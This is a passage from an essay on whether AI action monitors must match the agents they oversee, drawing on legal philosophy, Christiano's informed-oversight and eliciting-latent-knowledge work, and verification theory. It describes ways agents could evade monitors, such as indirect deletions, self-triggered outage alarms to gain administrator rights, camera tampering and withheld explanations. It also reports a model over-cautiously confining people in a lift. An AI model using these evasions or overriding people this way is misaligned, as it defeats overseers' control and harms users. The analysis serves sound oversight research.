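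He later called this feature of general words open texture. Lawyers have canons of interpretation, standard maxims for reading a text, such as the maxim that a list excludes whatever it leaves out. But Hart says in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that canons can reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it, because they are general rules themselves. This is essentially Kant's regress. *Eliminability of “Open Texture” of Law* (Kasatkin, 2019) defends the same conclusion against Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin.

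If Hart is right, a monitor needs to distinguish plain cases from the rest, which it can escalate to someone with the authority to decide them. That is a modest requirement, and it seems that a monitor much less capable than the system it judges could meet it.

The difficulty in applying a rule is noticing which cases are doubtful. Suppose an agent must never delete a customer's files. Running a delete command on one is a plain violation, but the agent might instead overwrite a file with an empty one, or move it to a folder that the system clears every thirty days. A monitor that looks for delete commands will treat these actions as plainly permitted, so it won't escalate them. To recognize that they are doubtful, the monitor has to know what the commands do and why someone might care.

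Hart's view also implies that a more intelligent monitor wouldn't find better answers in doubtful cases, because the rule doesn't contain an answer. A monitor that decides whether roller skates count as vehicles is making policy for the park, however intelligent it is, and the town may prefer to leave that to its council.

### Fuller's truck and the railway station

The example of the truck as a war memorial comes from *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958). Fuller stipulates that the truck is in perfect working order, so it is clearly a vehicle. Some residents think the memorial would be an eyesore and cite the ban on vehicles against it. Fuller asks Hart whether the truck belongs to the core or the penumbra. Neither answer is fully satisfactory, because the word "vehicle" covers the truck but it isn't clear that the rule should keep it out.

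Fuller explains easy cases differently. He says we can exclude a noisy car without asking what the ban is for, because the car has to stay out whether the purpose is quiet or the safety of people on foot. The case is easy because every plausible purpose leads to the same result, and the meaning of "vehicle" isn't enough to make it easy.

In Fuller's other example, a law fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was sitting upright and gently snoring while he waited for a delayed train at 3 a.m. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but hadn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger was sleeping, but the law is presumably aimed at people like the man with the blanket. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly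 thinks not.

Suppose a company forbids its agents to send customer data outside the company. One agent emails a customer her own invoice. Another copies the whole customer list to an internal folder that outside contractors can read. The rule's wording forbids the first action and permits the second, but its purpose suggests the reverse.

A monitor that handled both correctly would need some grasp of purposes, although Fuller's account of easy cases suggests that it might not need to identify the right one. It could list several plausible purposes, check the action against each, and escalate if the results differ. This is easier than working out what the company wants. But a monitor that doesn't understand companies will make a poor list, and leaving out a purpose could make a doubtful case look easy.

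Haryanto's check on purpose can make a verdict stricter but never more lenient, so in Fuller's example it could stop the man with the blanket but couldn't release the passenger. That limit may be sensible if missing a bad action is much worse than blocking an acceptable one.

Schauer treats the deeper dispute as being about how formal a legal system should be, and the answer can differ between systems. An operator can likewise decide that its monitor should enforce the text and accept some foolish verdicts. Fuller's examples show the drawback of that decision, but they don't show that a monitor can't enforce the text.

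### Dworkin's murderer and the ideal judge

In 1882 Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, apparently because he feared that the old man would change his will, which left Elmer most of the estate. New York's statutes on wills had no provision about heirs who murder. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the state's highest court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Two judges dissented. According to *Hart on Judicial Interpretation*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, the court applied a moral principle that was not part of the statute of wills.

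Ronald Dworkin made *Riggs* famous in 1967 by using it as an objection to Hart. He distinguishes rules, which apply or don't, from principles, which have weight and can be outweighed by other principles. The law sometimes lets people profit from a wrong. For example, someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough can acquire a right to cross it. So the court had to judge how much the principle against profiting from a wrong mattered in this case compared with the reasons for following the statute. It couldn't just apply a rule that wrongdoers never gain.

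This case is harder for a simple monitor than the roller skates. The wording clearly applied, since Elmer was the heir and the will was valid. A monitor that escalates cases it can't classify would have classified this one correctly and let him inherit.

Suppose an agent may take administrator rights for one hour whenever an outage alarm is active. The agent runs a test that overloads the server, which sets off the alarm, and then requests the rights. A monitor that checks whether the alarm is active will approve the request. To object, it would need to know that the agent caused the outage and realise that this matters, even though no rule mentions it. The operator could add an exception after the first such incident, as most American states have since done with laws that stop killers from inheriting. But that exception doesn't help with the first case or with new ways of profiting from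 a wrong.

In *Hard Cases* (1975), Dworkin describes an ideal judge called Hercules, who has superhuman skill, learning and patience. Hercules looks for the principles that best fit and justify the whole of the law, including statutes and past decisions, and decides the case by those principles. Dworkin argues that even hard cases usually have a right answer, the one Hercules would reach. Ordinary judges try to find the same answer and sometimes fail.

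A monitor on this model would need to consider all the operator's policies, its past decisions and the principles behind them, because any of them might be relevant to any action. This is the strongest argument in legal philosophy against a simple monitor, but it doesn't straightforwardly show that the monitor must be as intelligent as the agent. Hercules is good at understanding norms, and an agent might be far better than its monitor at mathematics or programming without understanding the operator's principles any better. And no real court comes close to Hercules's ability, so if that ability were required, nobody could apply the law.

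Hart replied in a postscript published in 1994, after his death. He conceded that he had said too little about principles, but he still thought that the law doesn't settle every case and sometimes leaves judges with discretion. If Dworkin is right, a more capable monitor should get more of the hard cases right. But on Hart's view, some hard cases have no right answer until someone with authority makes one, however capable the monitor is. Both could be partly right, in which case the operator also has to work out which kind each hard case is.

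### Moral particularism

An operator who wants a monitor to block unethical actions has a further problem, because some philosophers doubt that ethics can be written down as rules. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell argues that however carefully a person wrote a code of conduct, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike her as wrong. This could happen even if she hadn't changed her mind, because no code could fully capture her moral outlook. Drawing on Wittgenstein, McDowell reasons that if even continuing a series of numbers doesn't depend on an inner formula that guides us, there is no reason to insist that consistent moral behaviour must.

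Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, argues that the same fact can count in favour of one action and against another. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. But if the lender stole the book from a library, Dancy thinks the borrower has no reason at all to return it to the lender.

The same thing can happen with features that a monitor might check. An agent that encrypts a file before sending it is usually being careful, so encryption counts in favour of allowing the action. If the agent encrypted the file so that the company's leak detector couldn't read it, the encryption counts against it. A monitor that adds up points for each feature,

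score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

can't represent this with a single fixed weight for encryption, because the sign of the weight depends on the other features. The operator could instead list a verdict for every combination of features, but thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations.

Generalists, who think ethics rests on principles, have several replies. W. D. Ross held in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that some considerations, such as having made a promise, always count the same way, although others can outweigh them. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another, but deny that this rules out principles. A principle can include the condition, for instance that borrowing something is a reason to return it to the lender unless the lender stole it. Particularists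 answer that the list of conditions never ends, which is plausible but hard to prove.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith make the generalist argument most relevant to monitors in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They point out that people learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, largely in agreement with one another. They argue that this would be impossible if right actions had no pattern in common, so there must be a pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state.

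If particularism is correct, it is a bigger problem for written policies than for small monitors. A model can learn a pattern from examples even if its trainers couldn't put the pattern into words, which is close to what Kant meant by practising judgment. How large the model has to be is an empirical question, and the philosophical argument gives no reason to think it must be as large as the agent.

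### Most cases are easy

Formalists reply that philosophers and lawyers choose all these examples because they are hard. Hart himself accused the realists of this mistake. People rarely go to court when the law is clear, since the side that is bound to lose would be wasting its money, so the cases that reach judges are disproportionately doubtful. Schauer notes that the realist Karl Llewellyn knew this. Llewellyn said that litigated cases are about as typical of disputes as homicidal mania is of normal life.

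A monitor, unlike a court, reviews every action, including the routine ones. In Caldwell and colleagues' data, the testers agreed unanimously on about 88% of actions. This gives a rough estimate of the share of easy cases in one kind of work, though it could be too high or too low for others. The share would also fall if the agent were looking for gaps in the policy, because it would then propose unusually many doubtful actions, for much the same reason that courts hear unusually many doubtful cases.

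Formalists also say that predictable mistakes can be better than wise decisions that no one can predict. In a related argument against particularists, the generalist Brad Hooker says it is hard to rely on people when you can't tell what they will treat as a reason. Schauer's and Scalia's arguments for rules depend on a similar idea.

Suppose one monitor makes 300 mistakes in 10,000 actions, all of them among the 500 payments to new suppliers. A better monitor makes only 100 mistakes, but they could be anywhere. The company can eliminate the first monitor's mistakes by having a person check those 500 payments, while eliminating the second monitor's mistakes would require checking all 10,000 actions. So although the first monitor is worse on its own, it might well be the better component of a larger system.

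Predictability helps most with false blocks, which are annoying but which users can learn to plan around. If a monitor predictably misses a harmful action, an attacker can exploit the flaw repeatedly until somebody fixes it. So an operator that trusts its agent but worries about mistakes has more reason to value predictability than one that thinks its agent may be working against it.

### How far models disagree about one rule

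*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests how consistently language models apply written rules. It begins with a conversation in which GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple wants to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. The model shuts the doors and is still keeping them in the lift sixteen simulated hours later, when one of them is crying. It had interpreted "harm" so that the virus mattered more than imprisonment.

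The main experiment used 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, a list of principles for training them. One rule is "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open models with between 27 and 70 billion parameters then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The models had to answer yes or no.

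He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges answers yes, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

With five judges, a unanimous verdict has an entropy of 0, a four-to-one split has 0.72, and a three-to-two split has 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The rule that caused the most disagreement required a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the models failed to agree on it 94% of the time. Part of the reason is probably that most conversations have nothing to do with equality, and the models had no way to answer that the rule didn't apply. A reply about a spreadsheet doesn't recognise a right to anything, so a judge who reads the rule literally would call it a violation, while a more lenient judge would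 let it pass.

The researchers then wrote twelve instructions on how to interpret the rule, based on legal theories and canons, and gave all five models the same instruction each time. One instruction was to stick to the ordinary meaning of the words, roughly in line with Hart's core, and another was to serve the rule's purpose, as Fuller would. They tested the instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations.

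| What the reply must do | Entropy with no instruction | Entropy with the best instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The best instruction for each rule reduced disagreement by between a quarter and a third, but it wasn't always the same instruction, and an operator wouldn't know beforehand which one to pick. The best single instruction across all five rules was to assume that every word adds something to the meaning. It reduced the average entropy from 0.67 to 0.52, or by about 23%. Some instructions slightly increased disagreement. Telling the models to follow the purpose of the rule about human control raised the entropy from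 0.64 to 0.66, perhaps because they had different ideas of what that purpose was.

Models can also favor one interpretation without being instructed to. Where the ordinary-meaning and purpose instructions led to opposite verdicts, all five models' default verdicts tended to match the purpose instruction, though the strength of this tendency varied by model and it didn't hold for every rule. Replacing one monitor with another may therefore change how a policy is applied, even if its text stays the same.

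Rewriting the rules worked much better, at least by He and colleagues' measure. In this experiment a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each reply twelve times, once under each instruction, and the entropy measured how much the twelve verdicts differed. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters rewrote the five rules that had produced the most variation. In one version of the method, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites that led to consistent verdicts and stayed close to the original text.

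| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
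| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The reductions range from 72% to 95%. The first three rewrites turn a duty into a prohibition, which is much easier to apply to irrelevant conversations. For example, a soup recipe clearly complies with a rule against promoting torture, but it's unclear whether it complies with a rule to oppose torture. Prohibitions are therefore useful in a monitor's policy, although they require less than the duties they replace. For each rewrite in the table, most of the seven people who compared the rules thought the meaning hadn't changed substantially.

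They were less happy with another version of the method, which used prompting without any training. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can agree quite easily on whether a reply contains a song. Consistency is desirable in a monitor, but replacing a difficult question with an easy, irrelevant one can always increase it.

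Using one model as the judge can also hide disagreement about what a rule means. The equality rule divided the five models more than any other rule did, but it was the most stable of all 56 when Qwen2.5-32B applied it under different instructions, with an entropy of at most 0.029. Qwen2.5-32B interpreted the rule consistently, but the other models didn't share its interpretation. Rewriting a rule so that one model applies it consistently may therefore leave different models as far apart as before. The results from He and colleagues don't show whether this happens. They also don't show whether more capable judges would agree more, because the five models were fairly similar in size.

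The disagreement could still be useful to a designer who accepts Hart's picture, because a split among several cheap models is a sign that a case is doubtful. A monitor could consist of such a panel and escalate any case on which the models aren't unanimous. The share of cases escalated would depend heavily on how the operator words its rules. The panel would have escalated 94% of the conversations under the rule about equality and 21% under the original rule about freedom of thought, which was one of the least contested.

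## The case that the monitor must know what the agent knows

Even if all of an operator's monitors interpret every rule the same way, a monitor can allow a forbidden action because it has missed a fact that the agent knows. Similarly, a customs officer may know exactly which antiquities the law forbids exporting and still let a looted statue through because it is listed as a replica in the export papers.

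### How a more capable overseer can miss plagiarism

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on theoretical AI safety, calls this the problem of informed oversight. He imagines an overseer that trains an agent by scoring its actions. Even if the overseer is more capable than the agent, it may miss something bad that the agent does, because an overseer that sees only the finished output may not know what the agent knew when producing it.

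In Christiano's example, an agent is asked to write something original but copies from a book. The agent needs only that one book, while the overseer may have to search every book the agent could have used to detect the copying. Even an overseer who is a far better writer and critic than the agent might give the copied text full marks. A search engine with no literary judgment would catch word-for-word copying, though it would probably miss a borrowed plot.

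Christiano's other example comes from computer security. An overseer may see every bit that crosses a network connection and still have almost no idea whether the traffic is harmless. So seeing everything the agent sees isn't enough if the agent understands it better than the overseer does.

### Knowing at least as much about the action

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define how much an overseer assigned to an agent would need to know. We can find out what the overseer believes by asking it, but the agent might not answer honestly, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of inferring the agent's beliefs from how it works and what it does. For example, we can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves what it believes a pawn is worth. He leaves "reasonable" somewhat vague, but he rules out methods that do the hard thinking themselves.

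The overseer "epistemically dominates" the agent if, for every bounded quantity *X*,

𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Here 𝔼 is the expectation of an observer, such as the operator, 𝔼¹ is the overseer's and 𝔼² is the agent's. Φ is any suitably simple information about what the overseer and the agent believe. The equation means that, given any such information, the operator's best estimate of *X* is what she expects the overseer's estimate to be.

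Suppose the operator learns that the monitor estimates a 2% chance that an action will cause harm, while the agent's computation implies 90%. If the monitor dominates the agent, she should stay at 2%, because the monitor's estimate already accounts for whatever led the agent to 90%. If she has good reason to move towards 90%, then the agent has information that the monitor lacks.

A method of building overseers is ascription universal if, for any computation, it produces an overseer that dominates that computation. This definition compares beliefs instead of intelligence. If an agent proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor, and the backdoor would work, an overseer built by such a method knows about it. But an overseer can dominate the agent and still allow a harmful action if neither of them foresees the harm.

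The definition doesn't make a weak overseer good enough, either. Christiano is mainly interested in overseers slightly more powerful than the computations they oversee, and he doubts that any of the practical designs he lists would be universal without further ideas. One difficulty is translation. Suppose Alice and Bob are in a room, and an agent predicts what will happen there by simulating every atom. An overseer could check each step of the simulation without noticing that they are about to quarrel, because the steps describe only atoms.

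A narrower standard seems sufficient for an action monitor, where *X* is only whether the proposed action is allowed. The monitor then has to know at least as much as the agent about *X*, but it can know much less about everything else.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI that protects a diamond by running a vault whose machinery is too complicated for its owners to follow. For each sequence of actions the AI considers, a predictor generates the video that the vault's camera would record afterwards. People judge some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good.

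Some sequences protect the diamond. Others let a thief take it but tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond and looks equally good. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. The people watching the video don't have access to that information. Training a model to report it honestly is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

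The owners understand their own rule, and thinking harder about the video won't help them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical observations, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it is gone. Suppose a monitor blocks with probability *b* whenever it sees that video. Its false block rate is *b* in the first world, and its miss rate is 1 − *b* in the second. The two rates add to 100% whatever *b* is, so even an extremely intelligent monitor can't tell these worlds apart better than chance.

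*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a more general result in a mathematical model of monitoring. The messages a monitoring system can produce are exactly the "garblings" of its raw signal, meaning versions that someone could make from the signal alone, perhaps by adding noise. Processing a signal can lose information about the world but can't add any.

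The owners could train a model to answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using cases simple enough for people to know the answer. But two kinds of model would do equally well in training. One translates what the predictor knows into human terms, and the other predicts what a person would say after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on a model's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, even if all the training feedback is correct. The proof assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, and that nothing else in the training favours honest models over equally capable dishonest ones. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the model can learn their pattern, then any model that scores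 as well as possible will copy them.

The theorem doesn't show how often training would produce a dishonest model. Christiano and colleagues also look for worst cases, counting a method as a failure if they can describe a plausible world in which it breaks. An operator choosing a monitor for ordinary office work may reasonably care more about what usually happens.

### Lacking a fact and lacking an ability

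Friedl and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an AI might know something that a person doesn't. The AI may have made an observation that the person hasn't, or it may be able to interpret data that the person can't. As an example of the first, astronomers had worked out roughly where Neptune was from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but Johann Galle observed it in 1846 because he had a suitable telescope. As an example of the second, a drone may send its operator all the data from its laser scanner, but the operator still can't tell what objects are nearby because the data look like a meaningless cloud of points.

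In a hypothetical example of a missing fact, a company forbids its agents to delete the only copy of a customer record. An agent proposes to run `rm -r /data/orders-2023` to free up space. The monitor correctly interprets both the rule and the command, which would delete a folder of customer orders. It also knows that the company keeps a copy of the folder on a backup server, so it allows the deletion. But the backup server's disk failed on Tuesday. The agent saw this in an error log during another task, and the monitor never received the log.

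A more intelligent monitor with the same information would take into account that disks fail. If the backup is missing one day in fifty, the monitor could estimate a 2% chance of a violation. But its estimate would be the same every day, so it couldn't block the deletion on the day the backup is missing without also blocking it on the other forty-nine. A short program could make the right decision every day by checking whether the folder is on the backup server.

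*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example that is harder to fix this way. A coding agent proposes to rewrite part of a login system. It has inspected the code and knows that the change will expose a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which operations finish. As a result, some users won't be able to log in at busy times. The supervisor in Tong's example is a chief executive who can't read code, but even a monitor given all the code would need the skill to find the fault by reasoning.

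| What the monitor lacks | Would more intelligence help? | Would a lookup help? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the backup still exists | Hardly | Yes |
| Whether the new code has a race condition | Yes | Only if someone has already found and recorded the fault |
| The idea that backups matter | Yes | Only if someone else had the idea first |

The distinction is less clear in the last row, because knowing which fact to look up is itself an ability. Someone can work out beforehand which fact the monitor will need and build in the lookup, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Code's monitor information about whether a repository is public. An intelligent monitor can also infer a missing fact from other evidence, as the astronomers did with Neptune, but the monitor in the backup example had no such evidence.

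### Only the facts that matter

People who favour simple monitors can reply that most of what an agent knows is irrelevant. An agent that pays invoices may know a lot of chemistry, but its monitor only needs to know things like whether the company owes the money and whether the payee has passed its checks. The vault partly supports this reply. Christiano and colleagues point out that the owners don't need to understand how the tampering works, because an honest "no" to the question about the pedestal would be enough.

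But somebody has to know which facts matter before the action comes up. In the backup example, the crucial fact was in an error log that the agent had read for a different reason. Any of the thousands of things an agent comes across might matter to a later action, and if the monitor were given all of them, it would again have to interpret them.

A capable agent also selects the actions it proposes rather than choosing them at random. Suppose one plan in a thousand fools the vault's camera. A monitor that approved randomly chosen plans whenever the video looked good would wrongly approve at most 0.1% of them. Now suppose the AI considers 10,000 plans, ten of which fool the camera, and picks the one with the best video. If those ten show a flawless diamond and the others show the occasional shadow, the AI will pick one of the ten. It can do this without any wish to deceive, because it is only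 looking for good videos. A list of relevant facts that works for ordinary actions may therefore fail for the actions a capable agent selects.

### Facts that the agent lacks

An operator can also give its monitor information that the agent doesn't have. Suppose two agents each propose to delete one of the last two copies of a file, and neither knows about the other. Each deletion looks harmless to the agent proposing it. A simple monitor that counts the copies would allow the first deletion and block the second.

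Tong's model has private information on both sides. In its main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. The supervisor knows how much she values speed and safety, which the robot doesn't. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which she can't see from the floor. Fetching the item is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance that it isn't at 30%, so she expects

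0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49

and lets the robot go ahead, although the robot knows that the shelf isn't sound. She would intervene only if she thought the chance was above about 34%. If she could stop just the dangerous retrievals, the average result would rise from 49 to 301, before any cost of communicating.

So the supervisor's extra knowledge, a perfect understanding of her own priorities, doesn't make up for the fact she lacks about the bracket. A warning from the robot would solve the problem if she understood that the robot gives one only when the shelf is unsafe. Otherwise she keeps trusting her first estimate, and the robot, which loses something by sending a warning and expects her to ignore it, doesn't send one. In this model the robot and the supervisor want the same outcome. An agent with other aims might keep quiet even if it expected her to listen.

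With more sensors, the supervisor could learn about the bracket without the robot's help. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors in the vault is sensible, but they don't want to rely on the sensors, because a sophisticated enough AI might find plans that fool all of them. They also think it would be dangerous for people to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

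### Demanding reasons

A monitor could instead require the agent to explain each action. Christiano has suggested training an agent to produce both an action and an explanation, and rewarding it for the overseer's evaluation of the action plus the informativeness of the explanation. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. Suppose a plagiarised story scores 9 points if the overseer thinks it is original and 2 if the overseer knows where it came from, while a full explanation adds 3 points. The agent then gets 9 points if it hides the plagiarism, but only 2 + 3 = 5 if it explains it.

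Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can sometimes read their reasons without asking. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors with access to this reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the final output. In several examples from one small looped model, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, adding loops made the final answer shorter. The answer no longer mentioned how a cue in the prompt had influenced it, but the reasoning still did. These examples are hand-picked and aren't evidence that the model was hiding anything.

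Written reasoning can also leave out what the monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains that training shapes a model's reasoning to produce answers that earn a high reward, which doesn't necessarily preserve the details that matter to a monitor. Its method of further training substantially restored useful reasoning in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. But an operator would still need a way to check whether a particular explanation is complete, and would have to weigh the benefit against the risk that an agent uses its reasoning to manipulate the monitor. An agent could also convey what it knows through debates between models or formal proofs.

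A stricter monitor could reject every action whose justification it can't follow. Christiano has discussed an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that people can't understand. If people always refuse such proposals, they permanently give up many things the AI could do for them. They might approve a design because similar ones have worked before, but those may only have appeared to work, just as a vault's camera can still show a diamond after it has been stolen.

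This policy also fails to catch a justification that is easy to follow but incomplete. The agent trying to delete the old orders can explain that it needs the disk space and that the company keeps a backup. The monitor will fully understand this explanation but have no indication that the backup is gone.

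## The case that checking is easier than acting

An agent may search through thousands of possible actions before it finds one that works, but its monitor only has to judge the one the agent proposes. If judging takes much less ability than searching, a weak monitor could oversee a strong agent. It wouldn't need all of the agent's knowledge, as long as it received the relevant facts in a form it could check.

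Sudoku is the usual example. The solver gets a nine-by-nine grid with some numbers printed in it and must fill in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each number from 1 to 9. A puzzle with 51 empty squares has 9⁵¹ possible fillings, a 49-digit number. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these without trying them, but a hard puzzle can still take a person an hour. Checking a finished grid takes a couple of minutes and no skill, because the checker only has to look through the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirm that the printed numbers are unchanged.

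### Why the asymmetry holds for sudoku

Computer scientists put problems like this in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question, such as "Does this puzzle have a solution?", belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. More exactly, a set of questions *L* is in NP if there is a checking program *V* such that

the answer to *x* is "yes" if and only if some *y* exists with *V*(*x*, *y*) = 1,

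where the length of *y* and the running time of *V* grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of *x*. For sudoku (on grids of any size), *x* is the puzzle and *y* is the completed grid. The proof *y* is known as a certificate.

Easy checking is therefore part of the definition of NP. The P versus NP question is whether finding a certificate is harder than checking one. Most computer scientists believe it is, but nobody has proved it. Sudoku is weak evidence about problems in general, because people chose it from a class that contains only problems whose answers are easy to check.

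The definition is also one-sided. A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows of an equally short kind of proof that works for every puzzle without one. Many of the questions a monitor faces are one-sided in the same way. Someone can prove that a program has a security hole by pointing to the faulty line and showing how to exploit it, but to prove that it has none, they would have to account for every possible attack.

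Outside NP, checking can be as hard as doing, or harder. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as calculating it. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An examiner with an answer key can mark a maths competition without being able to solve the problems, and a good set of tests makes code easier to check in a similar way. Giving a monitor a list of public repositories is the same kind of preparation.

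### A program that halts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a counterexample to the idea that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever, since one that prints "hello" and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

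Commenters on Wentworth's post replied that a checker can accept only the programs it can verify and reject the rest. For example, it could accept only programs without loops or recursion. That would exclude most useful software, but the checker would never accept a program that runs forever, and anyone who just wanted a program that halts could easily write one that it accepts.

Some commenters also objected that Wentworth's programmer hands over too little, since somebody who writes a program that halts usually knows why it halts and could supply a proof. A proof can make checking much easier, as it does with semiprimes, which are products of two prime numbers. Multiplying two large primes easily produces a huge semiprime. There is no known quick way to confirm that the result is a semiprime from the number alone, but anyone who is also given the two primes can confirm it almost immediately.

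Wentworth answers that the checker may face an adversary. Sending a proposal back works if the checker can detect its own uncertainty, but an adversary will look for proposals that seem clearly fine and aren't. The checker that bans loops avoids this problem, because a program without loops halts no matter who wrote it. Checkers that rely on judgment, as many action monitors do, are still vulnerable. A language model may wrongly classify a program as obviously halting, and a capable agent might be good at finding such programs.

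It matters, then, whether someone else could convince the checker of its mistake. One commenter asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that we would mostly fail to notice such cases, even if they were common. The commenter answered that software allows a test, because a person who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in. The commenter had also looked at results from a contest for C programs that look innocent but do something malicious, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth's point still seems right for subjects without such a test.

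### Fridges, research and plans that save the world

Wentworth thinks most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano about whether people can safely delegate work to AI comes from the question of whether checking is easier than acting. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), he writes that most of the things in his house are worse than they needed to be, in ways he would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For example, a badly placed screen gives its owner a sore neck hours later, when the cause is no longer obvious.

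He uses choosing a fridge as an example of something nobody can check formally. He can't write a formula that is true exactly when a fridge is the best one for him, given his long-term values. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a fridge was the best one, he couldn't check the proof either, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether it makes the right assumptions about them. He has a similar worry about outsourced code, because stating precisely what the code should do can take as much work as writing it.

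Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that checking is much easier than generating in virtually every area of research and development. Testing a computer chip is far easier than designing one, and people can recognise an important scientific paper that they could never have written. Several commenters on Wentworth's post thought it misdescribed Christiano, who didn't reply there. One said that Christiano doesn't think checking is always easy, and that he considers it hard to tell whether a job candidate is any good.

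Another commenter pointed out that the faults in Wentworth's fridge don't show that building a better fridge is easier than noticing what is wrong with this one. This is a good reply on whether checking is easier than generating, but it is less reassuring for someone choosing a monitor, because checking also has to be easy enough for the monitor to do. If finding a plan takes an ability of 100 on some scale and checking it takes 60, a monitor with an ability of 40 can't check the plan, even though checking is much easier than finding it.

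Wentworth also argues that a single property can cause trouble if safety depends on it and nobody can check it. This applies to admissibility too, because a monitor that has confirmed nineteen of the twenty conditions for an action hasn't confirmed that the action is admissible.

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that if a far more capable AI produced an output powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AIs, people couldn't check it. The AI would consider options that people wouldn't think of, and its plans would take effect in a world that people only partly understand. If people could foresee everything a plan would do, the AI would have to be less capable than they are in that field. He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study it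 and still not understand why cold air comes out, because that depends on physics they don't know.

Christiano calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", mainly because it fits badly with experience in research and development. But that experience comes from people checking other people's work, so it may not apply when the difference in ability is much larger.

Yudkowsky's argument is about foreseeing all of a plan's consequences, but many of the checks a monitor makes are narrower. A medieval guard who had no idea how an air conditioner worked could still check whether its inventor had permission to enter the castle, though he couldn't enforce a rule against bringing in anything harmful. The argument is therefore a serious problem for rules about consequences, but much less of one for rules about who authorised an action or where data may go.

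### What one strong party can prove to a weak one

Both sides of this dispute mostly imagine a checker working alone, but theorists have also studied how much a weak checker can learn from a powerful party it doesn't trust. In an interactive proof, a limited verifier questions a prover who may have unlimited computing power and may be lying.

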